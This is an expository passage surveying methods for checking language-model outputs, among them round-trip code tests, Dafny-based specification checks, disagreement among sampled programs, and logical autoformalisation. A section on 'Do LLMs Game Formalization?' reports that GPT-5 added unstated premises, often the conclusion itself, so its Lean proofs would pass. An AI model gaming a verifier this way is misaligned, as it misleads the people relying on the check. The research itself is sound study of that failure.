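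A model can sometimes guess the missing code without a description. The researchers therefore repeated the test with the comment "TODO: Implement." in place of the description, and subtracted that success rate from the original one. On HumanEval, Gemini Pro succeeded in 34.8 per cent of attempts with its own descriptions and about 15 per cent without them, a difference of 19.6 points. It could therefore have managed nearly half of its successes from the surrounding code alone.

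Across seven models, round-trip scores correlated at 0.96 with ordinary accuracy on HumanEval. Allamanis and colleagues contrast this with the claim by Min and colleagues that consistency and accuracy are distinct. The two results are compatible. When the original code is correct, a model that preserves its behaviour is also correct, but in IdentityChain the model writes the original program itself, so it can preserve its own mistake.

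Starting from existing code also lets researchers test models on ordinary software without writing new problems. Allamanis and colleagues used 5,961 sections from 58 open-source projects and found that success rates varied widely between projects, which a single set of short exercises would not reveal. But a model could get a perfect score by copying the code into its "description". The length limit prevents this only for longer sections, and some were as short as 32 characters.

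### Clover's three-way check

A round trip checks a program against a description that a model derived from it. *Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a third item, formal annotations, which state in logic what the program requires and guarantees. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the annotations might require the list to be non-empty and guarantee that no number in the list is larger than the result and that the result is in the list. Without the second guarantee, a program could satisfy the annotations by returning a number larger than any in the list.

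Clover uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier that tries to prove that code satisfies its annotations. It compares each pair of code, annotations and documentation in both directions, which makes six checks. In five of them, GPT-4 reconstructs one item from another, and Clover compares the reconstruction with the original. The last two columns show how many of 60 correct textbook programs passed each check with one attempt and with up to ten.

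| Check | How Clover decides | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code against annotations | Dafny proves that the code satisfies them | 100% | 100% |
| Annotations to new code | Both programs give the same outputs on five inputs | 88% | 95% |
| Documentation to new annotations | Dafny proves that both sets are equivalent | 85% | 88% |
| Annotations to new documentation | GPT-4 judges whether both texts mean the same | 100% | 100% |
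| Code to new documentation | GPT-4 judges whether both texts mean the same | 97% | 100% |
| Documentation to new code | Both programs give the same outputs on five inputs | 82% | 93% |
| All six checks | | 75% | 87% |

The researchers also made four incorrect versions of each program by altering the code, annotations or documentation. All 240 passed Dafny's proof check because the code still satisfied its annotations, but none passed all six of Clover's checks, even with ten attempts.

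When only the annotations were too weak, the check that tries to prove the old and new annotations equivalent rejected all 60 programs, while no other check rejected more than 16. GPT-4 compared documentation leniently and often overlooked missing information. When both the annotations and the documentation were too weak, no single check rejected more than 43 of the 60 programs, but together the checks rejected all 60.

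Clover also found faults that its developers had not planted. They ran it on 33 programs that other researchers had translated into Dafny by hand. It rejected nine. Six of those were wrong, mostly because the documentation contradicted the stated requirements. The 24 it accepted were all correct. These are small samples of simple programs, and Clover applies only to tasks with exactly one correct output for each input.

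### Checking the specification

The annotations need checking because a verifier has no access to the request they came from. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one of two tools from late 2026 that address this problem, uses one model to translate the annotations into plain English without access to the request. A second model then compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the annotations described a list without its last element. The first model's translation described removing the last element, and the second model detected the difference.

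The researchers tested this on Clover's programs and added 118 correct versions whose annotations they had reworded without changing the meaning. In Clover's own test, every correct program was in its original form, so a checker could have done well just by recognising edited annotations. On the extended set, claimcheck accepted about 92 per cent of the correct annotations and caught about 94 per cent of the mismatches, for an average of 93.1 per cent. A single model that saw the request and the annotations together, with the same advice about what to look for, averaged 88.9 per cent.

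Hiding the request helps because a model that has read "remove the front element" tends to find that meaning in the annotations. The average fell to 90.1 per cent when the translating model could see the request. Stronger models may need less help. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a single call averaged 95.6 per cent, while a version of claimcheck that also showed the judge the annotations averaged 95.3.

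Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) use proofs to answer a narrower question, whether a specification allows only one output for each input. Their tool, *DafnyCert*, models two runs of a method on the same input and uses Dafny to try to prove that the results are equal. Dafny can use only the specification, not the code, so a successful proof means that the specification determines the output. If the proof fails, DafnyCert alters the code to search for a version that still satisfies the specification but returns something different.

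One method was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long. Its specification required only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original code correctly returned 462. DafnyCert replaced the whole method with an instruction to return 0, and Dafny accepted that too. The source benchmark had labelled this specification as strong.

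Silva and colleagues produced a proof or a counterexample of this kind for all 3,910 methods in their collection, 91 per cent of them automatically. The specifications of 3,323 methods allowed more than one output, and 16 per cent of the benchmarks' original labels were wrong. Anyone can recheck this evidence with Dafny, whereas claimcheck's verdict depends on a model's reading. But the two tools complement each other, because a specification that allows only one output can still describe the wrong task, and one that allows several can be right if the request was to find any nurse with a key.

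### Disagreement between sampled programs

Most software has no formal specification, but a model can easily write several programs for the same request. If two of them return different outputs for the same input, and only one output is correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two of its programs disagree on a randomly chosen input. They define its error as the probability that one of its programs returns a wrong output, and show that

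incoherence ≤ 2 × error

since every disagreement requires at least one of the two programs to be wrong. If a model's programs disagree 12 per cent of the time, its error must be at least 6 per cent. It may be much higher, because two programs can make the same mistake.

The result assumes that the task has one correct output for each input, and that the two programs are independent samples from the same model. The estimate is useful in practice only if the test inputs also resemble those the program will receive. Valentin and colleagues created their test inputs by altering existing examples, for instance by adding 1 to a number or deleting a letter. The request may not cover some of these altered inputs, so two reasonable programs could give different outputs for them.

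Researchers asked each of 16 models for ten programs per task and ran the programs on 1,000 inputs. They used two sets of Python problems, MBPP and HumanEval. Among tasks where a model's programs had an error, disagreement between the programs revealed one in 69 per cent of cases on MBPP and 66 per cent on HumanEval. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by correctness, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 on the two sets.

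The averages hide a large difference between models:

| Model | Tasks with errors that disagreement revealed (MBPP) | Same (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 70% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 48% | 30% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 28% |

The two Claude models made fewer errors on HumanEval than the other models, but they tended to repeat their errors. Claude 4 Opus's average error there was 6.3 per cent across all tasks and 6.0 per cent on tasks where its programs never disagreed. Agreement among its programs was therefore almost no evidence that they were right. Sampling at a higher temperature helps because it produces more varied programs. For GPT-4o on MBPP, raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 increased the detection rate from 54 to 81 per cent.

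Using several models also helps. In *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that disagreement across models tracked correctness more closely than disagreement among one model's samples. But different models still share many mistakes. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs from twelve models on 224 problems and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures had been independent.

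Nogueira and colleagues also calculated the benefit of taking a majority vote among five programs. Voting raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 per cent, only 44 per cent of the improvement it would have produced if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that figure fell below 30 per cent. The problems had precise instructions, so ambiguity can't explain most of these shared failures. Ambiguous instructions can cause more of them, as earlier experiments with human programmers had found.

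### Two programs with the same misreading

Suppose a hospital manager asks for a program to "list the nurses who didn't have a key on every shift". She wants everyone who lacked a key at least once. A model interprets this as nurses who never had a key, and writes two programs. Program A checks each nurse's shifts and drops the nurse as soon as it finds a shift with a key. Program B counts each nurse's shifts with a key and lists the nurse if the count is zero.

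| Nurse | Shifts with a key | Program A | Program B | What the manager wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0 of 3 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| Eli | 3 of 3 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Farah | 2 of 3 | Not listed | Not listed | Listed |

Both programs wrongly leave out Farah. They agree on every possible rota, so their incoherence is zero and more tests won't reveal the mistake. A proof would confirm that they are equivalent. A round trip would also succeed, since the model would describe Program A as listing the nurses who never had a key and then write another program that does the same.

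Comparing that description with the manager's request is more likely to reveal the mistake, because "never had a key" is clearer than the original wording. But a judge that reads the request the same way the model did would still miss the mistake. If a third program had listed Farah, the disagreement would have shown that something was wrong, though the fault might be in the request. Asking the manager what she meant would then be more useful than taking a majority vote, which would choose the wrong reading.

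### Using code to check prose reasoning

Code can also expose gaps in reasoning that a model writes in ordinary language. Li, Xu and Guo (2025), in *Reasoning-as-Logic-Units*, give the example of John, who has 13 Lego sets and plans to sell all his toys for $15 per set. He buys eight video games at $20 each and has $5 left, and the problem asks how many sets he still has. A model's written reasoning correctly said to add the money spent to the money left over, which gives $165, or 11 sets sold and two remaining. But its program treated all 13 sets as sold, so it returned zero.

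Their method, RaLU, makes the model reconcile the two accounts. The model first writes a program for the problem. An ordinary analysis tool then splits the program into units at points such as loops and "if" statements. For each unit, the model explains what the code does, judges whether it fits the problem, and rewrites it if it doesn't. RaLU checks a rewritten unit again before moving on, so that later units don't build on a mistake. Finally, the model uses the corrected units and their explanations to write its answer.

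With Llama 3.3 70B, RaLU solved 76.8 per cent of the problems in an extended version of HumanEval, compared with 67.1 per cent for the best alternative method. Gains were smaller where models already did well, as on school arithmetic, where DeepSeek-V3 rose from 96.8 to 97.1 per cent. The program's structure seems to account for part of the improvement. Using prose steps as the units instead lowered performance by about 5.5 per cent on mathematics and 4.4 per cent on programming. Checking one line of code at a time also did worse, because a single line often makes little sense without the loop or condition around it.

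RaLU can also make correct units wrong by rewriting them. Li and colleagues show that rewriting improves a unit's chance of being correct only if a larger share of the rejected units are correct after rewriting than before. For example, if 30 per cent of the rejected units were already correct, more than 30 per cent must be correct after rewriting.

The check on each unit also depends on the same model that wrote the program. The model judges the code by reading it, without running it to compare outputs, so it may approve a unit that rests on its own misreading of the problem. Li and colleagues say RaLU could work in other fields with small changes to its instructions, but they tested it only on mathematics and programming, where problems usually have a definite answer that a program can compute.

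## Whether complex claims can be formalised faithfully

A solver finds the contradiction in the night-shift sentences only if it receives suitable formulas. For harder claims, there may be no formula that expresses the claim, the formula may not mean what the claim means, or a machine may be unable to produce the right formula reliably.

The first problem is the least serious. VeriCoT's logic cannot express "might", but logicians have designed other formal languages for possibility, obligation, time and probability. Solvers for these richer logics are usually slower or less developed.

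It is harder to say when a formula means the same as a sentence. The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) argues that the question has no answer until someone specifies a vocabulary, the meaning of each symbol, and any background assumptions. For example, the formula Key(dana) could mean "Dana had a key" or "Dana was tired", depending on the meaning assigned to "Key". Once the meanings are settled, a formula is correct if it holds exactly when the sentence is true.

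Even then, several vocabularies may suit one sentence. The survey gives three formulas for "Every student passed some exam". The first uses a relation between students and exams, the second uses a single property, PassedSomeExam, and the third includes grades. All three are defensible, but only the first and third can represent which exam a student passed, and only the third can represent the grade. The formulas in a consistency check must also share a vocabulary. If one sentence becomes HadKey(dana) and another becomes a formula for "there is no key that Dana had", with separate symbols for keys and for having, the solver will find no conflict until someone adds a rule that connects the two.

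### Where to divide a sentence

Treating a whole sentence as one atom hides contradictions, as the labels P, Q and R did for the night-shift sentences. Combining several properties in one predicate can do the same. If a translator writes NightNurse(dana) for the second sentence but uses Nurse(x) and Shift(x) in the rule about every nurse, the rule no longer applies to Dana and the contradiction disappears. Machine-written formulas often contain such compound predicates. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, found symbols like WorksInNewsIndustryAndReportsOnEvents in a popular data set and had to split them by hand.

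Splitting sentences too far causes the opposite problem. "If Dana worked the night shift, she had a key" contains "Dana worked the night shift" and "Dana had a key" but asserts neither. A system that extracts both as facts will report a conflict with "Dana had no key", although the two sentences are consistent and together imply only that she didn't work the night shift. The same error occurs if the system reduces "Eli doubts that Dana had a key" to "Dana had a key".

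Splitting a claim into smaller ones can also break the link between two mentions of the same thing. "Dana had a key that opened the pharmacy" might become "Dana had a key" and "A key opened the pharmacy". The original sentence contradicts "Dana had nothing that opened the pharmacy", but the two pieces don't, because Dana's key could be for a bicycle lock while Eli has the one for the pharmacy.

Scope, the part of a sentence that a word like "every" or "not" governs, is a subtler matter. "Every nurse had a key" has two readings:

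- ∀x (Nurse(x) → ∃y (Key(y) ∧ Had(x, y)))
- ∃y (Key(y) ∧ ∀x (Nurse(x) → Had(x, y)))

The symbol ∃ means "there is". The first formula means that each nurse had some key, perhaps a different one, while the second means that there was one key they all had. Suppose the report adds that no two nurses had the same key. This fits the first reading but contradicts the second if there were at least two nurses. Both formulas have the same parts, so a list of the parts cannot show which reading the writer intended.

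### Four changes to the night-shift example

Small changes to the first night-shift sentence change both the logic needed to express it and the verdict. The other two sentences stay the same in each row below: Dana is a nurse who worked the night shift, and Dana had no key.

| New first sentence | What the logic must handle | Does a contradiction remain? |
|---|---|---|
| "Most nurses on the night shift had a key" | Counting | Only if the shift had one or two nurses |
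| "Nurses have keys" | Rules with exceptions | No |
| "If Dana had worked the night shift, she would have had a key" | Situations that may not have happened | Yes |
| "Dana probably had a key" | Probability | It depends on the evidence behind "probably" |

"Most" means more than half. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proved in 1981 that ordinary first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", has no formula for this that works for groups of every size. A translator can still express "most" when it has a complete rota. If the nurses were Dana, Eli and Farah, "most had a key" means that at least two of them had one, which first-order logic can express by listing the three possible pairs. Dana could then be the one without a key. If the rota lists only Dana and one other nurse, more than half means both, so the claim again contradicts Dana having no key.

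"Nurses have keys" is a generic, a general statement that allows exceptions. A logic of defaults can represent it as a rule that a nurse has a key unless other information contradicts this. The solver would first infer that Dana, a nurse, had a key, then withdraw the inference when given the statement that she didn't. Translating the sentence with "every" would produce a false alarm, while "some nurse has a key" would be too weak to support any conclusion about Dana.

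People who build data sets have made both mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the 28,000 sentences and formulas in the MALLS data set, and people checked the test questions. *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (Brunello, Geatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checkers' instructions allowed either "every" or "some" whenever a sentence lacked an explicit hint. The instructions accepted "there is a turtle that has a shell and can swim" as a translation of "A turtle has a shell and can swim". Brunello and colleagues prefer a formula about every turtle. That is closer, but one injured turtle that cannot swim would make it false, and most people would still accept the English sentence.

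Lenhart Schubert, a computer scientist known for his work on logical representations of English, criticises machine-generated rules such as "Giraffes give live birth" as too imprecise. REFLEX uses this statement in its belief graphs. If it becomes a rule about every giraffe, it implies that male giraffes and newborn calves give birth, and a solver that is also given some facts about biology will report a contradiction. Changing the rule to "most giraffes" doesn't help, since males and calves may well outnumber adult females. An accurate version would have to describe how giraffes are born. The loose rule is good enough for REFLEX, which only needed to choose the right animal from a list, but not for a checker that draws conclusions about individual giraffes.

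The sentence beginning "If Dana had worked" is a counterfactual, which suggests that she stayed at home. But the second sentence states that she worked, and on the standard theories of Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, the two together entail that she had a key. First-order logic's "if … then" leads to the same conclusion here, but it is unreliable for counterfactuals because it makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. If Dana in fact stayed at home, "if Dana had worked, she would have had a key" and "if Dana had worked, she would have had no key" would both count as true, and a solver would miss the conflict. Stalnaker and Lewis avoid this by considering the situations in which she worked that are most like the real one, and asking whether she had a key in those.

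A formula for a sentence containing "probably" needs to record which evidence the judgement is based on, and the sentence often doesn't mention it. For example, "Dana probably had a key" does not conflict with "Dana had no key" if the first is a judgement from the rota and the second reports a later search of her locker. If both are based on the same evidence, they do conflict, because nobody can be sure that she had no key and also think it likely that she had one.

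Whether the sentences contradict each other can also depend on how probable the premises are. Suppose the original first two sentences have probabilities a and b, and the third becomes "Dana probably had no key". The probability that Dana had a key is then at least a + b − 1. If a and b are both 0.9, this minimum is 0.8, which contradicts the third sentence. If both are 0.7, the minimum is 0.4, and the three sentences can be consistent. A checker that deletes "probably" would report a contradiction in both cases.

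### Form and content

These examples reflect older disagreements about how much of what people mean a formula can express. Propositionalism is the view that attitudes such as wanting, fearing and liking always have a proposition as their content. On this view, to want a key is to want it to be true that one has a key. Neil Sinhababu's *Advantages of Propositionalism* (2015) defends the view mainly by arguing that it gives better psychological explanations. For example, Dana asks Eli for a key because she wants it to be true that she has one and believes that this will be true if she asks him.

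Alex Grzankowski argues in *Not All Attitudes Are Propositional* (2015) that liking Sally or fearing snakes relates a person to a thing, and that attempts to turn such attitudes into relations to propositions fail. If he is right, a translator can still write Likes(dana, eli), because it is true or false that Dana likes Eli. But it cannot extract a further claim from the liking to compare with other claims. The criticism therefore limits how far a checker can break down such sentences, but they can still be formalised.

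Richard Montague claimed in *Universal Grammar* (1970) that there is no important theoretical difference between natural languages and the artificial languages of logicians. He and his successors gave precise formal treatments of many constructions that had seemed too untidy for logic. Their work is the best support for the view that formal structure can capture the content of a sentence.

Robert Brandom defends a different view, logical expressivism, in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). People correctly infer from "Pittsburgh is to the west of Princeton" that Princeton is to the east of Pittsburgh. The inference depends on the meanings of "west" and "east", which are not logical words. A defender of formal structure would add the missing rule as a premise, but Brandom answers that the inference was already good without it. In his view, people use logical words like "if" to state such inferences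 openly and argue about them. Many of these inferences also fail when new information arrives. A dry match will light if struck, but not in a room without oxygen, and nobody can list every such exception in advance.

A consistency checker is possible on either view. The main job is to write the formulas correctly if logical form is enough to judge an inference, but if Brandom is right that inferences also depend on the meanings of ordinary words, correct formulas will often be useless until someone supplies rules for those words.

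Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, provide some evidence on this. Their system, NL2FOL, splits an argument into a claim and a conclusion, finds the things and properties in each, looks for background rules that connect the properties, and only then writes a formula. A solver tests whether the conclusion follows. The researchers examined 100 of the system's mistakes and traced each to a stage:

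| Source of the mistake | Share |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong background knowledge | 54% |
| Separating the claim from the conclusion | 19% |
| Identifying properties | 13% |
| Writing the formula | 13% |
| Wrong label in the data | 1% |

In one case the system could not infer that a woman sitting on a park bench was in a park. The inference needed a rule with two conditions, that she was sitting on something and that it was a park bench, but the system searched only for rules that led from one property to another. A better search would fix this example, so the figures partly reflect a weak search method. Still, writing formulas was a minor source of error, and the largest source was the one Brandom's view would predict.

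Supplying background rules also introduces errors. For an argument about a tall man who loved cheese, NL2FOL added the rule that anyone who likes cheese loves it. The rule is false, but it did no harm there because the argument was a fallacy with or without it.

### How accurate machine translations are

NL2FOL's main results measure how well it detects fallacies, not how accurately it translates arguments into logic. With GPT-4o, it achieved an F1 score of 78 per cent on a set of common fallacies and 80 per cent on fallacies from news articles about climate change. F1 combines the share of flagged arguments that were fallacies with the share of fallacies that the system caught. It doesn't measure translation accuracy because a bad formula can still lead to the right label, and a good one can lead to the wrong label if a background rule is missing. The fallacies and the valid arguments also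 came from different sources, so the system may have scored higher by picking up on differences in style.

Brunello and colleagues' 2025 study measured how accurately language models translate sentences into logical formulas. The researchers gave each model a sentence and a list of symbols with their meanings, then used a solver to check whether the model's formula was logically equivalent to a reference formula. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the reference for 94 per cent of 159 textbook exercises and 80 per cent of 1,565 sentences from FOLIO, a widely used set of short stories with a formula for every sentence. Three weaker models scored 84 to 85 per cent on the exercises and 72 to 74 per cent on FOLIO. Because the researchers supplied the symbols, these figures do not measure how well the models can choose their own.

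Earlier studies disagreed about how well models translate, partly because they used poor measures. MALLS compared formulas in a way that ignored quantifiers, so a formula with "some" could get full marks when the right one had "every". FOLIO checked only whether the translated story led to the right verdict on its conclusion. One mistranslated sentence could therefore lower the score as much as ten, and several errors could cancel out and leave the verdict correct.

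Recognising a correct formula is a different skill from writing one. In another of the 2025 tests, models ranked seven formulas by how closely they matched a sentence. Two of the seven were correct and equivalent to each other. On FOLIO, o3-mini ranked these two highest in 94 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini in only 64 per cent. A model that writes decent translations may therefore fail to recognise an equivalent formula that looks different, which matters if it is used to check other translations.

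The reference formulas are often unreliable. For the 2026 audit, two reviewers trained in logic checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS. They judged that 42.5 per cent of the FOLIO entries and 42 per cent of the MALLS entries contained wrong formulas. They also judged 18 per cent of the FOLIO entries and 51 per cent of the MALLS entries to be ambiguous, meaning that two formulas with different meanings were both defensible even with a fixed vocabulary. Before discussing their disagreements, the reviewers differed on whether a formula was correct in 7 to 9 per cent of cases, so even experts sometimes disagree about what a faithful translation is.

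The corrections raised the models' scores considerably:

| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9% | 74.2% | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 61.5% | 49.0% | 68.0% |

Gemma reached 82.7 per cent on the unambiguous entries in FOLIO and 93.9 per cent on those in MALLS. None of the models in the table is among the strongest of 2026, so it is a poor guide to how well the best current models translate.

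The FOLIO figures look low compared with those from 2025 because the audit treated a whole story, about six sentences long, as one entry, so one wrong formula made the whole story wrong. That is a reasonable standard for consistency checking, where one bad formula can create or hide a contradiction. If a translator gets each sentence right 80 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all three night-shift sentences right only 51 per cent of the time. At 94 per cent per sentence, it gets all three right 83 per cent of the time, but fifty in a row less than 5 per cent of the time.

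A wrong formula doesn't always change the verdict, because some errors are in sentences that the conclusion doesn't depend on. When the auditors ran a solver on FOLIO's original formulas, its verdict on the conclusion differed from the data set's label 18 per cent of the time, far less often than the formulas were wrong. These errors matter less to anyone who only wants the verdict, but they make a correct verdict weak evidence of a correct translation.

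### Whether models game the formalisation

A translator could also produce an unfaithful formula because it is convenient, perhaps deliberately. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested for this in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025. Each problem had premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate them into Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, and then prove the conclusion or its negation. Lean checks the proof but not whether the translation matches the English, so a model could succeed by adding a premise that the problem never stated. Kim and colleagues call it gaming when an unfaithful translation allows a proof that a faithful one would not, whether or not the model intends to deceive.

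They used 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from a second set, Multi-LogiEval, and ran every condition three times. In three conditions the model wrote the translation and the proof together:

- In the baseline condition, it could prove the conclusion, prove the opposite, or answer "uncertain".
- In the directed condition, it had to prove a given answer or report failure. Each problem appeared twice, once with each answer, so a faithful translation should have succeeded at most once.
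- The nudged condition added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and left out the worked example of reporting failure.

In a fourth condition, the model translated the problem first and wrote the proof in a separate step, with instructions not to change the translation.

Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when the models handled translation and proof together. When the models could not prove an answer, they usually reported failure. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judged that 95 of the 124 proofs that reached a wrong answer rested on faithful translations. The hint seems to have had some effect, since 35 per cent of the wrong proofs in the condition with the hint had unfaithful translations, compared with 16 per cent in the other two conditions, but these percentages represent only 17 and 12 unfaithful translations.

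Separating the two steps made the problem worse. GPT-5 added premises of its own in 107 of 909 runs, despite the instruction, and in 59 of the 105 cases that the judge classified, the new premise was the conclusion itself. GPT-5 mostly added premises after earlier proof attempts had failed. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed a finished translation. A program that compares the two versions can catch GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's errors, because those were already there in the first step.

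One problem shows both patterns. Its premise stated that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and its conclusion was that the United States won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise as a fact about Tokyo, could not link Tokyo to the last summer Olympics, and added the conclusion as a premise, although it then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a fact about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had noted in its written reasoning that this reading would make the proof trivial.

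Kim and colleagues classify DeepSeek-R1's translation as unfaithful. That is debatable, because in a story about the Olympics, "in Tokyo" plausibly means "at the Tokyo games", and a human reader would make the same inference without noticing. The judge missed a clearer error, in which DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

A model could also translate the same sentence differently on different runs. One model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" with "there is" in one run and "for every" in another, which is a much stronger claim because it applies to everybody. When translation was a separate step, both models gave the same answer in all three runs on about 70 per cent of the FOLIO problems, compared with more than 90 per cent in the baseline condition. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to translations that varied between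 runs.

The finding that gaming is rare depends on how reliably gaming can be detected. When the researchers checked 50 cases by hand, they found six errors the judge had missed, such as one word replaced by another with a different meaning. They looked mainly at proofs that reached wrong answers or otherwise raised suspicion, and only sampled the correct ones, where an unfaithful translation is easiest to overlook.

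### Checking a translation without a correct answer

Outside a benchmark, there is no reference formula to compare a translation against, so developers look for other evidence that it is faithful. Their methods are themselves consistency checks, and each misses some kinds of error.

#### Back-translation

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) presents a method that translates a rule into logic, translates the formula back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a language model looks for the step that went wrong and repairs it.

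They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. On the first attempt, 45 to 67 per cent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs, 79 to 86 per cent passed. GPT-5.2 tended to attribute failures to the first step regardless of where the error was. When Claude diagnosed the failures instead, 91 per cent of GPT-5.2's traffic rules and 95 per cent of its wildlife rules passed. The rules that never passed often had exceptions, nested conditions, or a limit that depended on something else. In some, the back-translation turned an exception into a positive requirement, and the next step reversed its meaning.

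Passing the solver's check is some evidence that a translation is faithful. A separate NLI model compared each original rule with its back-translation and classified 15 per cent of the pairs that passed as unrelated or contradictory, compared with 31 per cent of those that failed. One of the researchers also read 25 formulas without knowing the solver's verdicts. This reading found no serious faults, and small faults in only 1 of the 14 formulas that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed, so most of these failures were false alarms about the original formula.

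A deeper weakness is that the solver compares the first formula with the third step's formula and never uses the original sentence. Suppose the first step drops "on the night shift" and produces the formula for "Every nurse had a key". An accurate back-translation gives that shorter sentence, an accurate second translation gives the same formula, and the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that an omission repeated in both formulas escapes the check, but so does any other error in the first step if the later steps are accurate. Passing is linked to faithfulness probably because rules that are hard to translate once are hard to translate three times. Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence is a more direct test, and *claimcheck* does this for program specifications, but it depends on a judge's reading of ordinary language.

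#### Concrete test cases

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, by Raza and Milic-Frayling, describes Semantic Self-Verification, a method that tests formulas on simple examples, as a student might test an equation written for a word problem. For each constraint in a problem, a language model writes one example that the constraint should allow and one that it should forbid. A solver then checks whether the formula allows the first and forbids the second.

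In one law-school admissions puzzle, Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A translation that mistakenly uses "some type" instead of "every type" allows both of them to repair televisions, as long as there is another type that they don't both repair. The solver finds that this formula permits the example "Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions", which should be impossible, and the model gets a chance to correct the formula.

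With GPT-4, the method verified 22 per cent of the answers to the law-school puzzles and 25 to 75 per cent of the answers on four easier sets. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the data sets, every verified answer was right. About 50 of these answers were to the law-school puzzles, so the true error rate there could still be up to about 6 per cent. These results also concern final answers, which can be right even when a formula is wrong. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the method verified far fewer answers, and none on two of the sets, but about 97 per cent of those it verified were right.

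GPT-3.5's failures show how a translator and its tests can share an error. The model translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the formula and the test case, so the test did not catch the error. In another problem, it used one symbol for both "nice" and "kind", and no test case included someone who was nice but not kind. The method also takes its list of constraints from the model's program, so it has no test for a constraint that the model left out.

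#### Comparing several translations

If a model translates a sentence several times, a solver can compare the results, as Amazon's checker does before it gives a verdict. This would flag the sentence about advertising and discounts, whose quantifier changed between runs. The survey by Brunello and colleagues describes a refinement in which the solver produces a situation where two formulas differ, and a language model is used to choose the formula that handles it correctly. A situation such as "There is a person who neither advertises nor offers discounts" is easier to judge than two formulas. In the 2025 tests, different families of models also tended to make different mistakes, so mixing them should expose more errors than repeating one model.

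If every translator turns "Nurses have keys" into a rule about every nurse, their formulas will match, but the solver can report a contradiction that isn't there. Disagreement between translators doesn't always indicate an error either, because a sentence can have two legitimate readings.

Two mistakes in translating "Every nurse on the night shift had a key" show how the checks differ. One reverses the claim to "Everyone with a key was a nurse on the night shift." The other omits the night shift, leaving "Every nurse had a key."

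| Check | Reversed rule | Missing condition |
|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, comparing formulas | Passes if the later steps are accurate | Passes if the later steps are accurate |
| Back-translation, comparing English | Caught if the judge reads carefully | Caught if the judge reads carefully |
| A night nurse with a key and one without | Caught | Passes |
| Several translations | Caught if another translator gets it right | Caught if another translator gets it right |

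The test cases miss the second mistake because the faulty formula correctly allows a night nurse with a key and forbids one without a key. A third test case, a day nurse without a key, would expose the mistake. But someone has to think of that case, and a model that overlooked the night shift once may overlook it again.

People can also share the checking with a judge model. In the audit by Brunello and colleagues, Gemma read each FOLIO formula and marked it correct, incorrect or doubtful. It marked about half of them correct, and more than 97 per cent of those were right. A reviewer who read the other formulas first could have brought the data set to 90 per cent accuracy after checking 20 per cent of the entries. Checking the same number in random order would have brought it to 76 per cent. A human reader is still needed, but can start with the formulas most likely to be wrong.

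### Mathematics as the most favourable case

Mathematics avoids many of these difficulties. Mathematicians define their terms, "every" has no unstated exceptions, and meaning doesn't depend on tense or on who "she" is. Large libraries of formal definitions already exist, so a translator doesn't have to invent a vocabulary for each problem. Amrollahi and colleagues add that a mathematician can usually read one formal theorem and compare it with the English version, whereas their Texas rules needed a vocabulary of almost 200 symbols and were too numerous to check by hand.

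In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a version of the proof for the proof checker Lean, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which almost none can. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

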